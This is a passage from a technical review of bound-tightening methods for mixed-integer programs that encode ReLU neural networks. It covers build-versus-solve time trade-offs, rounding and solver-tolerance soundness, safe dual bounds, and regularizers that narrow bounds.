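In verification around individual images, each image has its own domain, so a set of bounds is often used for only a few solves. Bounds valid for all images can be reused, but in MIPVerify's test this added far more solve time than it saved in build time. A model of an industrial process may be solved every hour over the same operating range, so the same bounds can be used for thousands of solves.

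### Networks that imitate quadratic functions

Grimstad and Andersson measured build and solve times on problems of increasing size. Each problem contained two networks trained to approximate random quadratic functions with one to six inputs. Gurobi minimized the first network's output while holding the second's fixed. They ran five problems for each number of inputs and limited each problem to 600 seconds, including the build.

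The table gives average build time plus average solve time in seconds. LR uses integer programs for the earlier layers and leaves out the later ones, and NO-R keeps the whole network exact. Both had a limit of one second per bounding problem. Parentheses show how many of the five problems Gurobi solved when it did not solve them all.

| Inputs | Hidden layers in each network | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | LR | NO-R |
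|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40, 20 | 0.07 + 0.42 | 0.29 + 0.30 | 3.8 + 0.24 | 37 + 0.21 |
| 4 | 50, 20 | 0.08 + 3.5 | 0.40 + 1.6 | 7.7 + 1.2 | 84 + 0.53 |
| 5 | 50, 30, 30 | 0.16 + 204 (4) | 2.3 + 138 (4) | 96 + 13 | 304 + 16 |
| 6 | 80, 40, 40 | 0.29 + 433 (2) | 6.0 + 295 (3) | 196 + 78 | 473 + 69 (3) |

With one to three inputs, interval arithmetic gave the lowest total time. With four, linear programs were fastest at 2.1 seconds, compared with 3.6 for interval arithmetic and 85 for NO-R. With five and six inputs, LR was fastest, and it was the only procedure with which Gurobi solved all five of the largest problems.

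NO-R spent so long computing bounds for the six-input networks that Gurobi had an average of only 127 seconds left for the main solve. Its solve time of 69 seconds is misleadingly low because it includes runs that stopped early when time ran out.

These rankings are for a single solve. With three inputs, the averages imply that linear programs would overtake interval arithmetic at the second solve. With four inputs, they give the following ranges:

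- Linear programs have the lowest total for up to 17 solves.
- LR has the lowest total for 18 to 111 solves.
- NO-R has the lowest total from 112 solves.

The slower methods give diminishing returns. With four inputs, replacing interval arithmetic with linear programs saved 5.8 seconds of solve time for each extra second of build time. Going from linear programs to LR saved 0.06 seconds per extra second, and going from LR to NO-R saved 0.009. NO-R's bounds also depended on the fixed output of the second network, so only later solves that keep that output at the same value could reuse them.

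### What the solver's presolve already does

Grimstad and Andersson suggest that interval arithmetic did well on the smallest problems because Gurobi's own bound tightening works well for small networks. They did not test this by switching that tightening off, but their explanation raises the question of how much bound tightening a solver already does.

Before branching, a MILP solver runs a presolve step, which removes unnecessary constraints and variables and tightens the bounds on those that remain. A common method takes one constraint at a time and bounds each variable using the ranges of the others. Applied to a neuron's weighted sum, this is interval arithmetic, so it misses the dependence between neurons. The solver can also work backward from a bound on the sum to bounds on its terms.

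Lastrucci and colleagues measured the effect of Gurobi's presolve on networks with two inputs. In one test, they started with four hidden layers of 126 neurons and removed 60% of the neurons. Presolve then changed the integer program as follows:

| | Before presolve | After presolve |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 1,022 | 757 |
| Variables | 616 | 559 |
| Binary variables | 204 | 200 |

This took less than a tenth of a second. With more neurons removed, presolve again eliminated about 26% of the constraints but less than 2% of the binary variables, so it simplified the program without proving many more neurons stable.

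The relaxation also remained loose after presolve, with a minimum of about −140, although the function the network approximates never falls below −6.6. Most neurons had already been removed from these networks, so the measurements may not apply exactly to full networks.

The results are consistent with the statement by Blin and colleagues that no solver extensively solves linear programs to tighten all variables. The solver can therefore derive most of what interval bounds provide, though there is no reason to withhold them when they take milliseconds to compute. Methods that consider several layers together are more likely to provide bounds the solver would not derive itself.

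### An oil field modeled with ten networks

Grimstad and Andersson also tested their procedures on the offshore oil field mentioned earlier. The task is to assign each of eight wells to one of two pipelines to maximize oil production. One network per well predicts its flow, and one per pipeline predicts the pressure at the top.

The model has two versions, each with 520 hidden neurons. In the shallow version, every network has two hidden layers. In the deep version, the well networks have four hidden layers of 10 neurons and the pipeline networks have five hidden layers of 20. The main solve had a limit of one hour, not counting the build. SEMI-RR keeps the earlier layers exact and relaxes the later ones. The gap is the difference between the best solution and the dual bound when the solver stopped.

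| Bounds | Shallow: build (s) | Shallow: main solve | Deep: build (s) | Deep: main solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.3 | 7.5% gap after an hour | 0.3 | no solution found |
| Linear programs | 1.6 | 4.7% gap after an hour | 2.5 | no solution found |
| LR, 60-second limit | 19 | 2,383 s | 220 | no solution found |
| SEMI-RR, 60-second limit | 115 | 15.5% gap after an hour | 274 | no solution found |
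| NO-R, 60-second limit | 613 | 20 s | 3,543 | 57 s |
| NO-R, no limit | 613 | 20 s | 10,161 | 5 s |

On the shallow version, NO-R made up for its build time in a single solve, taking 633 seconds in total compared with 2,402 for LR. The two NO-R rows are identical there because no bounding problem reached the 60-second limit. On the deep version, only NO-R's bounds allowed Gurobi to find any solution within an hour.

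Once a method makes the problem solvable, the next decision is whether to improve the bounds further. For the deep version, removing the 60-second limit added 6,618 seconds of build time and saved 52 seconds per solve. The break-even point is therefore

(10,161.2 − 3,543.2)/(57 − 5) = 127.3,

so the longer build pays off from the 128th solve. The published solve times are rounded to whole seconds, so the exact number could be anywhere from 125 to 130. For an operator who solves the model every hour, that would be a little over five days. If ten machines could divide the bounding problems perfectly, 13 solves would be enough.

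These figures come from one main solve for each set of bounds, and small differences in an integer program can change the solver's search considerably. If the 57-second solve had taken 30 seconds, the break-even point would rise to 265 solves.

On the shallow version, Gurobi took 40 minutes to finish with LR's bounds but still had a 15.5% gap after an hour with SEMI-RR's, even though SEMI-RR's bounds should be at least as tight as LR's when the bounding problems finish. All the runs on this version found the same best solution, so they differed only in how quickly Gurobi proved it optimal.

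The 128 solves must also use the same fixed pressure at the top of the pipelines, because NO-R used that value to tighten the bounds. If the operator changes the pressure, NO-R has to compute new bounds. Changing the rules for routing the wells would not affect the bounds, as long as the networks' input ranges do not grow.

Even with the tightest bounds, Gurobi could not solve the oil-field problem within an hour when the networks had at least five layers and more than 100 neurons.

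### Controllers that act over several time steps

Sosnin and Tsay measured the same trade-off for neural network controllers in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. They trained 100 deep networks with six hidden layers of 10 neurons each and 100 wide networks with a single hidden layer of 60 neurons. The networks imitated model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimization problem over a forecast of the system's behavior.

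One task was to find how far the system's state could move in a given direction after four time steps. The integer program contains a copy of the controller for each step, so the deep network becomes a chain of 24 hidden layers. A well-trained controller should bring the system back toward its target, so the true range of states should shrink over time. In an example with three time steps, only the exact bounds from integer programs shrank, while those from all the other methods grew exponentially.

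The table shows average times in seconds, with a limit of an hour per main solve. Gurobi solved the problem for all 100 wide networks with every set of bounds. For the deep networks, the average solve times include only the networks that Gurobi solved with every set of bounds.

| Bounds | Deep: build | Deep: solve | Deep: solved | Wide: build | Wide: solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 | 0.03 | 63 |
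| CROWN | 1.4 | 933 | 73 | 0.5 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Linear programs | 9.4 | 423 | 86 | 3.6 | 44 |
| Linear programs, four groups | 85 | 272 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| Integer programs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 | 431 | 7.8 |

The row with four groups uses the encoding described earlier that splits each weighted sum into groups.

To describe the set of reachable states with flat faces, a user has to solve the problem once for each face. The bounds do not depend on the direction, so all these solves can share them. For the wide networks, the averages give the following ranges:

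- Ordinary linear programs have the lowest total for one or two directions.
- Linear programs with four groups have the lowest total for 3 to 18 directions.
- Integer programs have the lowest total from 19 directions.

For the deep networks, integer programs have the lowest total time when there are four or more directions. The true break-even point may be lower, because the averages exclude networks that went unsolved with at least one set of bounds, and these were probably harder than average. The two designs have the same number of neurons, so the difference suggests that depth makes tight bounds more valuable.

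If the user only needs the smallest and largest value of each state variable, the main solves may be unnecessary. The integer programs that compute the bounds already give these values exactly, which may be enough to show that the controller is safe.

α-CROWN did poorly on the deep networks. Its build took seven times as long as the ordinary linear programs and gave a weaker relaxation. It ran for a fixed 20 optimization steps, and Sosnin and Tsay found that it needed longer to converge on deep problems than solving the linear programs directly. They also report that a GPU made little difference for networks this small, so the comparison may turn out differently for large ones.

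In a second task, the solver looked for the largest difference between the actions of the network and the original controller. Computing the bounds took at most six seconds with any method, while the main solves took 15 minutes or more on average. Computing bounds with integer programs was therefore worthwhile even for a single solve of the deep network, and it raised the number solved within an hour from 67, with interval arithmetic, to 73. The improvement was modest, probably because much of the difficulty came from the exact controller, which was also part of the main integer program and which tighter bounds on the network do not simplify.

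### Digit classifiers with and without deep layers

Badilla and colleagues measured this trade-off on the 96 digit classifiers mentioned earlier, which covered four architectures, from two layers of 800 neurons to ten layers of 100. Linear programs took less time than integer programs at every regularization strength. The difference shrank when the team set more of the small weights to zero, mainly because this made the integer programs much quicker to solve.

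They then tested how the bounds affected verification, using one network of each architecture and ten images, one per digit. Each pixel could change by up to 0.18. Gurobi had an hour to solve each problem with bounds from integer programs, linear programs or a quick formula that they call "naive".

The naive formula gives every neuron in a layer the same symmetric bounds, −M and M. To find M, it takes the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the layer, multiplies it by the largest upper bound in the previous layer, and adds the largest absolute bias. For the second layer of the example network, this gives

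M = 2 · 2 + 5 = 9,

so neurons A to D all receive the bounds −9 and 9. Interval arithmetic gives D the bounds −1 and 3 and proves A inactive. The naive formula cannot prove any neuron stable unless M is zero, because its bounds always lie on both sides of zero. It is never tighter than interval arithmetic, which takes almost as little time.

Integer-programming bounds led to the most problems solved to optimality, followed by linear programs and then the naive formula. When Badilla and colleagues counted the problems where the gap had fallen below 1%, however, linear programs did best overall. The results also varied by architecture:

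- On the shallower networks, all three kinds of bounds reached a gap below 1%, and even the naive formula worked well.
- On the network with two layers of 800 neurons, linear programs did better than integer programs.
- On the deepest networks, integer programs did best.

Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb. They did not subtract build time from the hour allowed for verification, because its importance depends on how often the user solves the model. Subtracting it would have favored linear programs further. Since they left it out, build time cannot explain why linear programs sometimes beat integer programs in the test. With only ten images per architecture, chance differences in the solver's search are a likely explanation.

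The naive formula worked well on shallow networks, which suggests that interval arithmetic would have worked at least as well there. On deep networks, the test compared linear programs only with this weaker formula, so it does not show how much they improve on interval arithmetic.

The difference between linear and integer programs grew from layer to layer, so Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and integer programs in the deepest layers. Sosnin and Tsay suggest the opposite order, with tighter methods early and faster ones later, as RefineZono does.

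Integer programs improve on linear programs most in deep layers, which is a reason to start there. In early layers, however, they are smaller, and any improvement carries forward to later layers. RefineZono's results show that starting with early layers can work, but none of these experiments compared the two orders on the same networks. With either order, interval arithmetic is a better choice for the fast stage than the naive formula.

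### Many copies of the same network

Build time also grows when one integer program contains many copies of a network. *DCEmbed* introduces a method that searches for good solutions without binary variables for the neurons, and compares it with the usual encoding after optimization-based bound tightening.

In one of its test problems, a network with four hidden layers of 32 neurons predicts whether a water sample is safe to drink. The model divides a limited amount of treatment among up to 800 samples, each of which needs its own copy of the network. Bounding every neuron after the first layer in all 800 copies takes 2 · 96 · 800 = 153,600 programs. At a limit of 0.1 seconds each, these take up to 256 minutes, compared with the three minutes allowed for the main solve. About 89,000 of the 102,400 neurons still needed binary variables afterward.

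The table shows how many samples each approach made safe within the three minutes, averaged over three trials. Build time does not count toward the limit. Gurobi Machine Learning is Gurobi's own package for encoding trained networks.

| Samples | Gurobi Machine Learning | Tightened encoding | DCEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| 200 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 26.3 |
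| 800 | 0 | 4.3 | 31.3 |

The tightened encoding did worse than Gurobi's package on the smaller problems and better on the larger ones. The two may differ in more than their bounds, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of tightening.

A planning problem with up to 4,913 copies of a one-layer network gives a more direct comparison, because the same encoding was run with and without tightening. Tightening removed about 46% of the binary variables in the largest version. But the two encodings gave equally good solutions on four of the six problem sizes, and each did better on one of the other two.

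Tight bounds may have helped little because the solver was set to find good solutions quickly rather than prove them optimal. Such bounds directly improve the dual bound but only indirectly help the solver find solutions. These tests therefore don't show that the long build would be wasted for a user who needs a proof.

Copies of a network could also share bounds, which would shorten the build. For the water problem, computing one set of bounds over a box containing every sample's possible inputs would take 192 programs, or about 19 seconds at the same limit. These bounds would be looser for each sample, so the main solve might take longer. *DCEmbed* does not test shared bounds.

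### Choosing a method

The table suggests a starting point for different situations. The sizes come from the experiments above and are not sharp limits.

| Situation | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 120 neurons in shallow networks, one solve | Interval arithmetic | Grimstad and Andersson, one to three inputs |
| One or two hidden layers, a few solves | Linear programs | Grimstad and Andersson, four inputs; Badilla and colleagues; Sosnin and Tsay, wide networks |
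| Three or more hidden layers, and a main solve that takes minutes | Integer programs without the later layers, with a short limit on each | Grimstad and Andersson, five and six inputs |
| The problem fixes a network's output | Integer programs that include the later layers | Grimstad and Andersson, oil field |
| A deep chain of network copies, and at least four solves | Integer programs | Sosnin and Tsay, deep networks |
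| Hundreds or thousands of copies in one program | One shared set of bounds | Untested |

Interval arithmetic becomes a poor choice as depth increases, even if the number of weights stays about the same. Lastrucci and colleagues trained networks of different depths and widths, each with roughly 200,000 parameters. The average distance between the interval bounds was around ten billion with 20 hidden layers of about 100 neurons, and much smaller with two layers of 455 neurons. Width matters too, because it increases the number and size of the bounding problems.

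With many processors, as in the rolling-horizon experiments, integer programs can be worthwhile sooner. None of these experiments supports using them throughout very large networks, and Grimstad and Andersson consider the encoding itself unsuitable for networks with thousands of hidden neurons. Verification around a single image is an exception, because most neurons may be stable there.

The break-even numbers come from average times, not from experiments that varied the number of solves. They also depend on the solver version, because a newer one could speed up the bounding problems and the main solve by different amounts. The oil-field experiments used Gurobi 8.1, the digit-classifier experiments used Gurobi 9.1, and the controller experiments used Gurobi 10.

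A user who cannot predict the solve time can start the main solve with fast bounds and let it run for as long as it would take to compute tighter ones. If the solve has not finished by then, the user stops it, computes the tighter bounds and starts again. For a single solve, the total time is at most twice what it would have been with the tighter bounds from the start. This guarantee follows from arithmetic, but none of the experiments tested the strategy.

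## Can rounding errors and solver tolerances make a bound wrong?

Computers round the sums in interval arithmetic, and LP solvers accept small errors, so a computed bound can lie slightly inside the true range. The integer program then excludes some valid inputs, which can lead to a false proof. Valid but very large bounds cause a different problem. A solver may accept a binary variable of 0.00001 as 0, and a large big-M constant turns this error into a large neuron output. This adds behavior that the network lacks and can produce false counterexamples.

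### Rounding in interval arithmetic

Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits and single-precision numbers about 7. After each operation, the computer normally rounds to the nearest number it can store, which may be below the exact result. With only three digits, 2.00 + 0.004 would give 2.00, so an upper bound computed this way would be 0.004 too low.

The rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n times the relative error of one operation, multiplied by the sum of the products' absolute values. If a neuron has 256 inputs and these absolute values add up to 1,000, the error is at most about 3 · 10⁻¹¹ in double precision and 0.015 in single precision.

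Outward rounding keeps the bounds valid by rounding up at every step when computing an upper bound and down when computing a lower bound. In the three-digit example, the upper bound becomes 2.01. The software can also compute the sum normally and then widen the interval by the largest possible rounding error, which it calculates using the sum of the terms' absolute values. In double precision, either method usually widens the bounds by a negligible amount.

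Linear bound propagation needs the same protection because it also rounds its sums, although it has no solver tolerance since it doesn't use a solver.

Only some verifiers take this precaution. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that PyRAT uses rounded interval arithmetic and that the ERAN package's versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding errors. It lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

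### Solver tolerances and safety margins

Solving a linear program adds another source of error, because the solver stops when its answer is within set tolerances. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for constraints and for the optimality test, and 10⁻⁵ for integer variables. These tolerances are absolute, so they stay the same whether a variable ranges up to 1 or up to a million.

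The optimality tolerance can make an upper bound too low. The solver may stop even when moving a variable by one unit would improve the objective by 10⁻⁶. If the variable can move by 1,000 units, the solver may miss an improvement of 0.001. With 1,000 such variables, the bound could be too low by 1 in the worst case, though the actual error is probably much smaller.

An error in the linear program's optimum does not always make the bound invalid for the network. In the example network, the linear program gives h1 + h2 an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2, so a small error would leave the bound valid. But the linear program's lower bound of 0 is exact, so even a small error could make it invalid. The same is true of exact bounds from integer programs.

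The simplest remedy is to add a safety margin, a small number such as 0.0001, to every upper bound and subtract it from every lower bound. Blin and colleagues widened their bounds this way. The margin takes almost no computation and loosens the integer program only slightly, though a few neurons with bounds very close to zero may keep binary variables they do not need. However, a fixed margin does not guarantee that the bounds are valid, because the possible error grows with the number of variables and their ranges.

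### The safe dual bound

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, proposed a correction that gives a valid bound even if the solver's answer is inaccurate. Consider the linear program

minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and L ≤ x ≤ U.

Here x contains all the variables of the bounding problem, and L and U are finite limits on each of them. To get an upper bound on a pre-activation a, we minimize −a and reverse the sign of the result.

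1. Choose any vector y ≥ 0 with one entry for each constraint in Ax ≥ b.
2. For every feasible x, the product yᵀ(Ax − b) is at least 0. Subtracting it from the objective can only lower the value, so cᵀx ≥ cᵀx − yᵀ(Ax − b).
3. Rearranging the right-hand side gives cᵀx ≥ yᵀb + (c − Aᵀy)ᵀx.
4. Write d = c − Aᵀy. The smallest value of dᵀx over the box is easy to find, because each variable can move separately to whichever end of its range gives the smaller product.

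The result is the safe dual bound:

cᵀx ≥ yᵀb + Σ min(dⱼLⱼ, dⱼUⱼ).

The solver computes approximate dual values along with its solution, and these are used as y. If rounding has made the entry for an inequality slightly negative, the software sets it to 0. The entry for an equation, such as the one that defines a pre-activation, may have either sign. An inaccurate y makes the bound looser but never invalid.

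We can test this on the example network by maximizing h1 + h2, which means minimizing −h1 − h2. The two upper lines give these constraints:

- (x1 + x2)/2 − h1 ≥ −1
- (x1 − x2)/2 − h2 ≥ −1

The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. The best y is (1, 1), which gives −3, so h1 + h2 ≤ 3.

Suppose the solver instead returns y = (0.999, 0.999), a much larger error than usual. The three parts of the bound are then:

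- yᵀb = −1.998
- the entry of d for x1 is −0.999, which contributes −0.999
- the entries of d for h1 and h2 are both −0.001, which contribute −0.002 each.

The sum is −3.001, so h1 + h2 ≤ 3.001. If we treated the two entries of −0.001 as zero, we would get 2.997, which is below the linear program's true maximum. The correction is small because h1 and h2 have small ranges. If their upper limits were both 200, the bound would be 3.397.

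In *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, Steffy and Wolter therefore consider this method an excellent choice when the variables have tight limits. It can fail if limits are missing, as they were in 31 of their 59 test problems. For ReLU networks on a bounded domain, interval arithmetic with outward rounding provides limits for every variable, so this is not an obstacle.

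The calculation needs directed rounding. The software cannot compute c − Aᵀy exactly, so it encloses each dⱼ in an interval and then rounds the final sum down. The constraints must also be valid as stored. For example, the slope u/(u − l) of a triangle's upper line is rounded, so the software may have to raise the line slightly.

Mistakes in a rounding correction can cause larger errors than the rounding itself. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima of Linear Programs*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in the 2004 paper's formulas for constraints with limits on both sides. In one test problem with a minimum of −18,000, the printed formula gave an invalid lower bound of about −3,023, while the corrected one gave −18,963. They discovered the errors after their branch-and-bound software produced contradictory results. They recommend evaluating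 the bound directly in interval arithmetic, which is simpler and gives a tighter result.

The method adds little to the time needed to solve a linear program. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, says it takes O(n²) operations when all variables have finite limits. Solving the linear program in exact rational arithmetic would give the tightest valid bound, but Steffy and Wolter note that this can be much slower.

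### Safe bounds from integer programs

Bounds from integer programs are harder to protect from numerical errors. The solver's dual bound combines bounds from many search nodes, each computed by solving a linear program that has its own errors. To make the result safe, the solver has to correct the bound at every node where the search ends and prove that each node it discarded as infeasible has no solution. A user who receives only the final dual bound cannot make these corrections afterward.

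Some solvers do this work internally. Cook, Koch and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, combined exact arithmetic with faster floating-point calculations. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (2024) added bound tightening with safe rounding to an exact solver, improving its performance by 23% on a standard set of test problems. Exact solvers are still slower than ordinary ones. Most of the experiments described earlier used Gurobi or CPLEX, so their integer-programming bounds are reliable only up to numerical error.

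### How a large constant leaks

With the default integrality tolerance, Gurobi can accept z = 0.00001 as 0. The constraint h ≤ uz then lets an inactive neuron output up to 0.00001u. If u is 1,000,000, the output can be as high as 10, even though the bound is valid and the network would compute 0.

The lower bound can cause a similar error when the neuron is active. If the solver accepts z = 0.99999 as 1, the constraint h ≤ a − l(1 − z) allows the output to exceed the pre-activation by up to −0.00001l. With l = −1,000,000, the output can again be wrong by up to 10.

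The table shows how the leak at z ≈ 0 depends on the upper bound and the tolerance. Gurobi's smallest permitted tolerance is 10⁻⁹.

| Upper bound u | Leak at tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Leak at tolerance 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.000000003 |

The last row matches neuron D's interval bound. The first row is also plausible, since interval bounds were about ten billion apart on average in the trained networks with 20 hidden layers mentioned earlier.

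A leak enlarges the set of solutions that the solver accepts, so it can produce a false counterexample but cannot by itself hide a real one. The user can detect a false counterexample by running the network on the returned input, but the verification question then remains open. In an optimization problem, the solver may report a better optimum than the network can produce.

Lowering the tolerance reduces the leak but carries risks. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* states that very small tolerances may significantly increase run time. *Integrality*, from the documentation of AIMMS, a modeling system that uses Gurobi, says the solver may also falsely conclude that a problem has no solution. A verifier searching for a counterexample would treat that answer as proof that none exists. Tightening u from 1,000,000 to 100 reduces the leak as much as lowering the tolerance from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, without this risk.

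Large constants can also make a solver wrongly report that a problem is infeasible. In a Gurobi example unrelated to neural networks, changing the units of a linear program's variables by random factors of up to 10⁸ should not have affected the optimal value, but the solver reported that the program was infeasible or unbounded. Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients within about six orders of magnitude of each other, whereas network weights near 0.001 and a big-M constant of ten billion are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

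Tjeng and colleagues say that their tight encoding dramatically improves numerical conditioning, meaning that small errors affect the result less. This is plausible given the size of the leaks, but for their ablation tests they report times, search nodes and timeouts, not numerical errors.

Users who cannot tighten the bounds can use indicator constraints, which may give more accurate solutions but often increase processing time. They can also turn on the setting described in Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*, which targets this kind of leak and is off by default.

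### From the verified network to the deployed one

The integer program models a network that computes its weighted sums exactly, but the deployed network rounds them, so even a perfect solution may not hold for it. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their implementation. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that complete verifiers can give wrong answers because of numerical error.

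An integer program can include the deployed network's rounding by adding an error term to each pre-activation:

a = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + e, with −E ≤ e ≤ E.

The constant E is the largest rounding error the sum can have. It is calculated from the weights and the bounds on the previous layer's outputs, so tighter bounds also reduce E. The calculation is valid as long as no number becomes too large for the computer's format. Merging stable layers also requires care, because the merged layer rounds differently from the two original layers.

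Murray studied the gap for a faster kind of verifier that does not use integer programs. Such a verifier calculates how quickly the difference between two label scores can change as the input moves, and certifies an image if the correct label's lead is larger than the greatest possible change. He tested one that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too.

Murray tested three ordinarily trained image classifiers running in single precision and found false certificates only for tiny input changes, with a total size between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificates for test images, though a search cannot rule them out. But he showed that someone who controls the weights can create networks with ordinary accuracy for which some certificates at the usual sizes are false. The certifier's assumption is therefore riskier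 when the network comes from an untrusted source.

Murray then developed a certifier that requires a larger lead to cover the network's rounding errors. The table compares it with ERAN's GPU implementation of DeepPoly. It shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified, first without the deployed network's rounding and then with single-precision rounding.

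| Dataset | DeepPoly, without | DeepPoly, with | Murray, without | Murray, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

DeepPoly lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks, even though the test counted only part of the single-precision rounding. DeepPoly adds an error for each product, and these errors grow through the layers, whereas Murray's method adds one error term to the final margin. Comparing the absolute percentages is less informative, because the methods certify differently shaped sets of input changes and the training was designed for Murray's kind of certificate.

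DeepPoly's losses suggest that pre-activation bounds could also become much looser if they had to account for single-precision rounding in a deep network. Neither method lost any certificates in double precision, however. Both failed to certify anything in half precision, which has about three significant digits.

FMIPVerify uses a mixed-integer program that accounts for the deployed network's rounding. Murray notes that its tests used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his.

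Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems. CBMC gave the most correct answers, solving 375 problems in its best configuration, but it gave wrong answers on another 69. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in its best configuration but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

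## Can a network be trained or altered so that its bounds are tighter?

Penalties added during training can narrow the bounds and make more neurons stable, and removing weights from a trained network usually narrows the bounds too. In tests on networks that imitate known functions, these changes often shortened the solver's run time more than computing better bounds for an unchanged network did. But most of them produce a different network, and a proof about the new network may not hold for the old one.

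### A penalty on unstable neurons

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the network's error on example data. A regularizer is an extra term in that objective, multiplied by a strength λ. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues proposed one for stability in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2019). Plate and colleagues (2025) write it as

−Σ sign(u) · sign(l),

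summed over all hidden neurons. An unstable neuron adds 1 to the penalty and a stable one subtracts 1. Training cannot use this form directly, because a small change in the weights almost never changes a sign. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a smooth version, which for one neuron is

−tanh(1 + u · l).

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For neuron D, with interval bounds [−1, 3], the product u · l is −3 and the penalty is 0.96. If both bounds had the same sign, the penalty would be below −0.76. Interval arithmetic uses only sums, products and maxima, so the training software can calculate how each weight affects l and u.

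Tsay reports that adding this penalty to adversarial training reduced the number of unstable neurons and considerably shortened verification with integer programs. Plate and colleagues add that verification was also faster with this penalty than with one on the size of the weights, because more neurons were stable.

Tsay found the penalty much less useful for networks that imitate a function over a whole operating range. In one test with 125 hidden neurons, the average number of unstable neurons fell only from 125 to 124.5, and the solver still ran out of time. He suspects a weak gradient, and the formula supports this. If a neuron's bounds tighten from [−10, 10] to [−10, 5], the penalty stays at almost exactly 1, so training gains almost nothing from the change. Verification around a single image starts from narrower bounds, where tightening changes the penalty more.

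Tsay's own version uses the distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and 0 for a stable one. In the same example, this distance falls from 10 to 5, so it still guides training when the bounds are wide.

### Why smaller and fewer weights narrow the bounds

In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's bounds is

u − l = Σ |wᵢ| · (Uᵢ − Lᵢ),

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the limits on the previous layer's outputs. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute values of all weights, so it reduces the factors |wᵢ| in every layer, and the reductions multiply with depth.

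Shrinking every weight equally would not make the bounds relatively tighter. But the network still has to fit its training data, so the penalty favors networks that achieve the same output with less cancellation. In the example network without its ReLUs, the two contributions of x2 cancel, so setting both weights on x2 to zero leaves the function unchanged. This lowers the sum of absolute weights from 6 to 4 and the interval radius from 4 to 2, which is the exact radius.

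Pruning sets weights to zero after training. Lastrucci and colleagues state as a proposition that this never widens any interval if the remaining weights stay fixed. This holds for the pruned layer, since each |wᵢ| either stays the same or becomes zero, but it can fail for later layers once we clip the outputs at zero.

Suppose a third-layer neuron G has the pre-activation hD − 3hE − 1, where interval arithmetic puts hD between 0 and 3 and hE between 1 and 5. G's bounds are [−16, −1], so it is inactive and always outputs 0. If we prune the weight on hE, the bounds narrow considerably to [−1, 2], but G becomes unstable. Its output can now range from 0 to 2, which widens the bounds of any neuron that receives it. This can happen only if the pruned weight multiplies a value whose range excludes zero. Such cases evidently did not outweigh the narrowing from pruning in Lastrucci and colleagues'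 experiments, where the average width fell as they pruned more, even though they retrained the remaining weights.

### Several changes compared on the same functions

Plate and colleagues (2025) compared training methods and changes to trained networks on the 1,080 networks described earlier. The three functions were Peaks, Himmelblau's function and Ackley's function, which has many small dips. The team trained the networks without L1 regularization and with it at five strengths.

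They also tested clipped ReLUs, which cap each neuron's output at a constant M, and dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, which forces the network to store the same information in several places. They tested dropout on additional networks, for Peaks only.

Each row of the table compares networks that differ only in the listed change. Width, linear regions and solve time are ratios to the unchanged network, so values below 1 are reductions. The last column gives the number of problems solved within 300 seconds, before and after the change.

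| Change | Width, u − l | Stable neurons (percentage points) | Linear regions | Solve time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 | +21 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 151 → 287 of 360 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 | +15 | 1.09 | 0.21 | 151 → 326 of 360 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | +12 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 151 → 352 of 360 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | +22 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 151 → 358 of 360 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻³ | 0.01 | +38 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 151 → 349 of 360 |
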